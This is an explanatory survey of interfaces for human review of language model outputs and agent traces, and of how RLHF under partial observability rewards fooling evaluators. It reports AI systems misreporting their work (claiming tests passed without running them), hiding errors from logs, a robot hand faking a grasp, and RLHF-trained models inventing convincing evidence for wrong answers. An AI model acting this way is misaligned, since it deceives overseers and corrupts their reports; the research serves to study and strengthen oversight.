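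The main advantage may be in finding rare failures. In a separate case study, a participant writing a prompt for journalistic feedback found that the prompt failed in one of 50 responses. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, someone who reads five responses has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while someone who reads 50 has about a 64% chance.

The colours depend on the responses sharing a structure. When one participant generated poems and stories, the software highlighted nothing because the texts varied too much. In other cases it highlighted so much that users couldn't tell the groups apart. Instead of comparing whole responses, *Evalet* (2025) extracts fragments from many outputs and maps what each fragment does, with a separate map for each evaluation criterion.

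### Comparing two models on many prompts

Developers testing whether a new model is better than the old one may have thousands of pairs of responses to compare. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for analysing these comparisons when another language model rates the responses. The tool shows how often each model wins on different types of prompt, the rater's most common reasons, and phrases that one model uses much more than the other. Users can click through to the individual responses.

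The rater judges each pair several times. Its scores run from 1.5 if model A is much better to −1.5 if model B is much better, and A wins if the average is above 0.3. Suppose four of six ratings are 1 and the other two are −1. The average is about 0.33, so A wins, although a third of the ratings favoured B. The overall win rate does not show this disagreement, but users can open the individual ratings in the tool.

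Language models also summarise the rater's reasons and suggest themes for grouping them. Each of these steps can introduce errors, so users need to check the responses themselves. In a study with six people at Google, one participant read low-scoring examples to see whether the rater was working correctly. Another hid the scores and tried to predict them. A third noticed a theme about conciseness, checked the word counts, and found some very short, faulty responses.

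Kahng and colleagues observed how people used the tool but didn't test whether the users' conclusions were right. They also report that the tool attracted over 400 users, which is better evidence of demand than of accuracy.

### How formatting and length sway votes

Many evaluators still see two complete responses side by side, including on websites that rank models by public votes. They can see bold text, headings and lists before reading anything.

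In 2024 the voting website Arena began to correct its rankings for length and formatting by adding them to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta_f\Big)$$

In this formula, θ is the strength of each model, Δ_f is the difference between the two responses in a feature such as length, and γ_f measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a later ranking that also corrects for how long responses take to load.

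Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a voting website run by the French government. In a statistical model with five types of formatting, bold text had the strongest link with winning. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which means about a 54% chance instead of 50% if the two responses were otherwise equal. The increase in odds was smaller, at 11%, when the statistical model also included length and several measures of language.

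In this fuller model, length raised the odds by only 8.3%. On Arena's site, then called LMArena, length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, about eight times the coefficient for headings. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because length also had the largest coefficient in the French data when Zilinskas and colleagues modelled only formatting and length. That coefficient shrank when they added measures of vocabulary, some of which depend on length.

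Bold text was linked much more strongly to votes after a single question (30%) than to votes later in a conversation (7%). Formatting may matter less once people have more evidence about the two models. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

Correcting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The corrected ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because better models may format their responses more clearly, and the correction would then remove part of their real advantage. Correcting for formatting alone slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with each of the seven capability tests the team checked, although none of the differences was statistically clear. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that change only the formatting.

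*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people were more confident in a model's answer when its explanation was longer, but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The participants judged single answers, so the effect on side-by-side votes could be larger or smaller.

The influence of formatting also depends on the responses people compare. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found structured formatting in more than 60% of the data from voting websites, but in less than 30% of PRISM, a dataset about value-laden topics.

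Splitting responses into claims could reduce the influence of formatting, because DxHF's lists don't show the headings and bold text of the original. Length would still be visible, since a longer response usually produces a longer list. Shi and colleagues didn't test either effect, and they excluded pairs with very different lengths, where length would matter most.

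## Showing the long work records of language model agents

A language model agent may take dozens of steps before it writes a short answer. If it guesses or makes a mistake in one of them, the answer can be wrong and still look plausible. Many interfaces therefore also show the execution trace, the record of the agent's steps.

### What a trace looks like

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which an agent browses the web, runs code and edits files. The user types in a task and approves a plan that lists the steps in plain language. As the agent works, each step appears as a banner with the agent's actions listed under it, next to a live view of the browser. When the agent completes a step, the interface collapses that step's actions to save space. The run ends with a written answer, which users can check by reviewing the actions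 or asking the agent follow-up questions.

Most of an agent's trace doesn't help a person check its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had two researchers go through 96 traces of web agents and mark the steps a person would need to see to verify the result. On average, only 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in a trace were needed. The others included failed attempts, scrolling, page loads and abandoned searches.

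A full list makes the three useful steps hard to find among nine others, but a summary that merges several steps into one sentence may leave out the detail that made one of them wrong.

### Errors people missed in the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested Magentic-UI's trace and several alternatives in three studies with 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

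In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might if they left an agent to work in the background. They could change the plan, step in or try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

| Task | Wrong final results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save a website's tuna appetizer recipes to a file | 5 of 10 |
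| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The aquarium task involved two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who would visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

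Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the two-year-old gets in free and the family's passes cost $300. If the agent guesses $30 for the five-year-old, it calculates a saving of 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) − 300 = $140. If the real price is $20, the saving is only $100. The arithmetic is right either way, so checking it won't reveal that the child's price was a guess. In the third study, most participants checked calculations like this and often missed errors elsewhere.

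The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching the screen at the right moment. The assumption seems to have come from the website's design. Visitors to the aquarium's site have to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently left it empty. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington.

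Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Even a perfect trace wouldn't have established the right answer, because the aquarium charges different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price and the third weekend prices.

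### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand:

- The *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes, connected in order.
- The *citation* design explains the answer in a short text with underlined phrases.
- The *specification* lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside those the agent met. Below this is a list of assumptions the agent made.

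In each design, users could click to see screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and could still open the full trace. The table roughly shows how each display would handle the two problems in the aquarium task.

| Display | Guessed youth price | Assumed residency |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | One line among many, if the agent mentioned guessing | An empty tick box in a screenshot |
| Flowchart | A box such as "find ticket prices", as in a correct run | Nothing, because the agent took no action |
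| Citation | A price whose screenshot doesn't support it | Nothing, unless the text mentions it |
| Specification | An unticked requirement or a listed assumption | A listed assumption |

The specification has an advantage here because it can include things the agent failed to do, but only if a person or program recognises that the agent made an assumption.

Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the output was correct. They could also answer that there was not enough information, which the team counted as the right answer for some tasks.

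| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People spent longer with the specification and opened the full trace more often (eight times, versus four for the flowchart and two for citations), which may explain some of its advantage. Some participants complained that it was disconnected from the context of what the agent had done.

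On average, participants liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when asked which display would best help them check an answer, they ranked the full trace first because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process can mislead

Half of the 12 participants accepted at least one wrong output because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process" themselves. But a wrong run can follow the same process as a right one. In the aquarium task, a flowchart would go from ticket prices to pass prices to the calculation, whether the agent had read the youth price or made it up.

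A summary of the agent's process is better at exposing a missing step than a step done badly. One participant correctly rejected an output because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child. But if the agent takes the right step and does it badly, the summary may look the same as one of a correct run.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for graphs. The software it describes turns a finished run into a graph of operations and the data passed between them. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained errors. They understood the runs better and found more errors with the graph than in a prompt-only condition. This is compatible with the weak result for flowcharts, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared flowcharts with other summaries. Participants in the graph study succeeded mainly when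 they cross-checked several sources of evidence, so the graph may have been most useful as a guide to what to check.

### Check marks and false confidence

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the text and screenshots behind it. Requirements had a green check mark if the agent had met them, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red X if the evidence contradicted them. Twelve new participants judged four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Participants had about five minutes per run, and half of the outputs were wrong.

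| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong output | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy with the two interfaces differed by two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs with each interface. The difference came from correct outputs, two of which participants rejected when using the ordinary trace. The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more.

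With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct output than when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so a manager could no longer use low confidence to choose which accepted outputs to recheck.

These numbers are tentative because the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved when finding errors includes zero, and the one for the increase in false confidence barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88 on a standardised scale). Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the interfaces. People would probably make less effort in everyday use.

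The check marks may have caused some of the false confidence. The team wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green check mark next to any requirement the agent claimed to have met, such as finding the youth price, even if the claim was wrong. To an evaluator, the check mark would look like independent confirmation, although it only repeated the agent's claim. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they didn't test a version without check marks.

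Automated tests can have a similar effect on programmers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code had to pass some automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

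People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were a better sign of whether they had caught the defect than their ratings of confidence. Thoroughness averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. People used the scale differently, so these ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person's work on different tasks.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single warning won't keep people alert for long.

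### Reopening the pages an agent used

HANSEL uses a language model to pick the pages on which the agent's answer relied, then reopens them as live web pages with the same search terms and filters. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong town, the user can correct the location on that page. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and 80% of the pages it picked were among those marked.

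In a study with 14 people, Zhang and colleagues compared HANSEL with an interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces included the full trace. The researchers asked participants to submit the correct answer to each task. One task, about a children's museum, was nearly identical to the aquarium question. When participants answered correctly, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They answered 82.1% of tasks correctly with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference of four answers out of 56 that was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants found the right answer 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% without it.

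Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, much more than accuracy did. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly. They made much the same mistake as the people who trusted a reasonable process.

If an agent answers from memory without visiting a useful page, HANSEL has no evidence to display, and users can take the empty screen as a warning. But HANSEL shows only the path that led to the agent's answer and leaves out abandoned plans. If the cheapest flat was on a page the agent never opened, users can't learn that from the display.

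### Looking up facts and judging the work

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer gain in accuracy. Its interface shows several long-running agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Users can open each agent's trace in four views: a feed with separate styles for reasoning and tool calls, a timeline of how long each activity took, a detailed log for debugging, and a console with the commands the agent ran.

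Eight people answered questions about traces from two research tasks, training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical questions. Each person used AgentGUI for one task and an existing dashboard for the other. The average time per question fell from 145 seconds with the dashboard to 90 seconds with AgentGUI, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Both differences were statistically significant, although the team notes that a low score of 50% with the dashboard affected the accuracy result.

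The questions covered the agent's activities, use of time, output files, commands and problems during the run, and participants were told where to find the relevant information. Answering them is a different task from judging whether the agent's work is right. A good interface helps people quickly look up the answer to a question like "What youth price did the agent use?" To judge the work, an evaluator has to think to ask about the youth price, then compare the agent's figure with the aquarium's website. The residency problem is harder still, because the evaluator has to think of a question the agent never considered.

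AgentGUI may well help once someone knows what to look for. The study didn't test whether people would notice an error without a question to guide them.

### Automated audits

In AgentGUI, a language model called the manager can also check an agent's work. The manager breaks the task down into criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and the agent's files, and gives a verdict on each. It then either marks the task as solved or tells the agent to read the report and continue. Because the manager inspects the files as well as the trace, it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

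Zhao and colleagues tested this with small language models that had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient record. They ran each model 50 times and had a larger model audit the incomplete runs.

| Size of the agent's model (parameters) | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

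The audits used at most 1% of the total tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most, probably because it often tried to save files to locations that its software blocked. When the audit showed that these files were missing, the agent saved them again.

The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so the files could have been full of mistakes. The team also reports no comparison with agents that simply got a second try. Because the program had already picked out the incomplete runs, the experiment doesn't show how often the manager would send finished work back. An audit like this might reveal that an agent never delivered its aquarium calculation, but it might not reveal that an agent had guessed a price.

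### What agents report about their own work

Users often read only the message that an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these final reports with the agents' stated plans and action logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

This figure is low mainly because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions can't cover more than 4/59, or about 7%. "I updated the settings files" counts as covering one action even if the agent edited twelve files.

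The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading or editing files. They scored the list with F1, which is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the list and the log. The average score was 0.20. A low score can come from an accurate but short list. For example, a list of six actions that all match entries in a log of 59 would score 12/65, or 0.18.

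It is usually harmless for an agent to leave routine steps out of its report, but more worrying for it to claim a result without taking the action that would produce it. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to add its changes to a project), but the log contained no command that would have created one.

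It is hard to tell how common such claims are. The researchers had a language model check claims against the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 55. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, compared with 36% by hand. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall rate. The hand-checked rate can't be generalised either, because the 99 claims were not a random sample. Automated audits may be too lenient if they rely on a model that reads an agent's claims next to its log.

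### Do reports describe the plan instead of the work?

Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether their reports then described the plan rather than what had actually happened. They turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of action types and calculated a "repair index":

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

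LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |R| is the number of actions in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it and reads it again, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so the index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

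The median index was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

Part of this rise is built into the formula. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every step of the plan. Any part of the report that matches the plan then also matches the log, so the index can't be above zero, whatever the agent writes. The positive median index for the sessions that departed furthest from their plans is better evidence than the rise itself.

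An incomplete report was also only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports left out just 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces should mark any result the agent claims if no action in the log verifies it. This would flag "All tests pass" when the agent had run no tests. A similar check could flag a youth ticket price that appears on none of the pages the agent visited.

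### Catching problems before the final review

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides checking finished traces, the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies on live websites with 48 people. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often users encountered problematic actions than how well they corrected them. When the strategy involved a plan, agents took fewer problematic actions, but users did not improve as much at stepping in once a problem was visible. Whether users stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

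In the aquarium task, the agent could have resolved the residency problem during planning by asking where the family lived. The missing youth price came up only during the search. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users can't anticipate many such decisions, and that asking about every one would overburden them. An interface therefore needs a way to identify which guesses are important enough to interrupt the user.

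## What the evaluator cannot see and how training exploits it

When an agent is trained on people's judgements, what the display leaves out can affect what the agent learns. In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object, and evaluators approved. OpenAI then changed the display by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth.

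Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF learns when the evaluator sees only part of what happened (partial observability).

### From what happened to what the evaluator believes

Lang and colleagues describe the path from behaviour to reward like this:

1. The agent goes through a sequence of states s. Its true return G(s) is the total reward it deserves by the evaluator's own values.
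2. The display turns the sequence into an observation O(s), such as a video or a log.
3. The evaluator forms a belief B about what happened, which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might lie behind the observation.
4. The evaluator compares two observations by their expected returns under this belief, and chooses according to the usual logistic formula.
5. The learning algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it credits each judgement to the sequence that really occurred.

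With enough comparisons, the algorithm therefore learns the believed return instead of the true one:

$$G_{obs}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a hand hovering in front of the object is worth 0. Both look the same on the video, and the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand is grasping the object, so both have a believed return of 0.8. Training therefore doesn't favor the real grasp, and if hovering is easier to learn, the agent will probably learn that instead.

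### An agent that hides its errors

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the evaluator also dislikes the concealment.

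A successful run has a return of 1 + 10 = 11, a visible failure 1 − 5 = −4 and a hidden failure 1 − 6 = −5. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely. The believed return of such a log is then (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the policies compare as follows:

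| Policy | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with a normal log | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.0 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |

The normal log is actually best, but training selects the policy that hides errors. The evaluator scores a visible failure at −4, but hiding the error makes the log ambiguous, which the evaluator scores at −2.

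A more suspicious evaluator would help only if the suspicion were very strong. If the evaluator believes with probability p that a silent log hides a failure, they estimate its return as 1 − 6p, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure whenever p is below 5/6. So an evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure still rewards hiding. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated evaluator, the agents' behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

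### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe such policies using two kinds of error. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its believed return falls short of its true return, or zero if it doesn't. They average each error over a policy's runs and compare the result with that of a reference policy, usually the one that is best by true return.

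A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when its overestimation error and believed return are both higher than the reference policy's. Hiding errors meets this definition. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3, and half of all runs are hidden failures, so the average error is 1.5, compared with zero for the normal log. The definition depends only on the effect on the evaluator, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

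*Overjustification* occurs when a policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. The agent gives up something of value to correct a poor impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

In their example of overjustification, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The installation again works half the time. From this point on, success is worth 5, failure −1 and stopping 0. The log normally shows failures but not successes. A "verbose" setting also shows successes, but fills the log with text the evaluator doesn't want, which lowers the value of success to 4.

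A silent log could mean that the agent succeeded or that it never tried. The table compares a suspicious evaluator, who thinks success is 10% likely when the log is silent and values a silent log at 0.5, with a trusting one, who thinks success is 90% likely and values it at 4.5.

| Policy | True return | Believed return (suspicious) | Believed return (trusting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop without trying | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
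| Install with the normal log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the suspicious evaluator, training leads to overjustification by selecting the verbose log, which lowers true return by 0.5. With the trusting evaluator, training selects an agent that does nothing and gets credit for a success.

The best policy is to try installing NumPy with normal logging, but no level of evaluator trust leads training to it. Trying the installation this way sometimes produces a visible error, while stopping always produces a silent log, so stopping always looks better to the evaluator. More careful evaluators couldn't fix this, because the log doesn't contain the information they need.

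### Why training produces at least one of them

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever the policies with the highest believed return differ from those with the highest true return, the policy that training selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy.

The theorem assumes that a given sequence always produces the same observation, that the evaluator chooses by the logistic formula, and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest learned return. The evaluator can hold any belief, however unreasonable, as long as it doesn't depend on which policy is being trained.

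The proof rests on one equation. For any policy π, with bars for averages over its runs, J for its average true return and J_obs for its average believed return:

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{obs}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The left side is the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Replacing the truly best policy with the one training selects raises the believed return and lowers the true return. Both sides therefore rise by the same amount, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. In the CUDA example, the right side rises from 0 to 1.5, entirely because overestimation increases. In the NumPy example with the suspicious evaluator, it rises from −2.25 to 0, entirely because underestimation decreases.

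The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or how often training selects a worse policy. The result also depends on the evaluator's belief staying fixed. Someone who knew that the agent always hid its errors would read a silent log as a failure, and the believed return of hiding would fall to its true value of 3.0. Lang and colleagues prove that believed and true returns match for any evaluator who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. But the policy keeps changing during training, and evaluators can learn how it has changed only from the display.

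### Language models that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence with language models and real evaluators. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and they had only three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, using tests they wrote themselves if they wished.

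The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the questions, the team trained with two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar answers and one based on votes from the Arena website. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

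| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, because evaluators used the full three minutes for questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds compared with 540).

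After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version written before training.

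### Doubts about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the models lacked information too. In the question task, the reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't reward an answer for agreeing with it. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which was too short to settle the answer for about 86% to 88% of questions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

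A later version of the experiment based on Arena votes used a newer model and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and it gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the model no longer earned more reward while getting worse at the task.

The missing text doesn't seem to fully explain the original result, although Chandna and colleagues say it does. In one of their own tests, they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or prompts may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

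They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They found that the training code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues reply in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in practice, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage imitates people who have no time to check it.

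The acceptance rates still show that a model trained this way can mislead people who have the passage in front of them, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of partial observability, because it gives two equally persuasive arguments the same score whichever answer the passage supports. The experiment therefore illustrates Lang and colleagues' theory better than it measures the risk in well-run training.

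### Showing more of what happened

OpenAI's white lines worked because they let evaluators distinguish two situations that had looked the same. In the CUDA example, a log of every command and its result would do this too. The believed return of hiding errors would then fall to 3.0, and training would select the normal log.

This remedy depends on someone noticing the blind spot, and there may be other blind spots. More views also take more time to check. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted wrong answers, just as people reviewing agents' traces missed errors that were on the screen.

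Sometimes the evaluator gives a judgement before the important evidence exists. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, played by another language model, who couldn't see the products' features. When the simulated shoppers rated the advice straight after the conversation, satisfaction ratings rose during training while the shoppers' actual benefit fell below zero. One chatbot told a shopper who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, although neither did.

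Liang and colleagues then simulated what would happen after the purchase and showed this to the evaluator before asking for a rating. Both satisfaction and actual benefit now rose during training, and a study with human participants also found improvements in both. The simulated outcomes can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that errors give the chatbot no reason to mislead people as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot says. This protection would be lost if the simulation assumed the chatbot's claims were true. The simulation would also miss any harm that appears only after the period it covers.

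### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Developers can also leave the display unchanged and correct for its effect on the evaluator. Lang and Forré (2025) explain this with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If developers know that the evaluator believed the hand was grasping the object, they can treat the approval as a reward for grasping and train the agent to grasp the object.

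The NumPy example shows how the correction works. Suppose developers know that when the log is silent, the suspicious evaluator gives success a probability of 10% and stopping a probability of 90%. The evaluator's choices show that they value a silent log at 0.5, and their comparisons between unambiguous logs show that they value stopping at 0. If x is the value of a quiet success, then 0.1x + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, so x is 5, the correct value.

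Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four versions of their two examples. Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four. An algorithm given the evaluator's exact beliefs found the best policy in three.

Nobody knows a real person's beliefs this precisely, and beliefs differ between people. Lang and colleagues prove that if exact beliefs would be enough to determine the returns, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But people looking at a complex system don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states.

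Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's belief as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the object", with a number for how strongly the evaluator thinks each one is present. Developers wouldn't need to know the exact list if they had a model flexible enough to represent it. Lang and Forré suggest building that model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

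### When comparisons cannot settle the reward

Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to recover the true rewards from their choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. The table compares the true rewards with an alternative with the same average.

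| | True rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a normal log | 10 | 0 |
| Success with errors switched off | 10 | 20 |
| Average, as revealed by choices | 10 | 10 |
| Return of installing with a normal log | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Return of installing and hiding errors | 3.0 | 8.0 |

Both sets of rewards predict the same choices, so more comparisons can't distinguish them. But under the alternative rewards, hiding errors is by far the best policy. This happened in the one simulated test where knowing the evaluator's beliefs didn't help. In another version of the CUDA example, the same ambiguity remained but the algorithm still found the best policy under the true rewards, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

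In general, comparisons can't detect a change G′ to the returns if its believed average is zero for every observation o:

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o) \, G'(s) = 0$$

Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the returns only if no set of rewards for individual states can produce a nonzero change in returns that leaves the evaluator's expected returns the same. Even then, they determine the returns only up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

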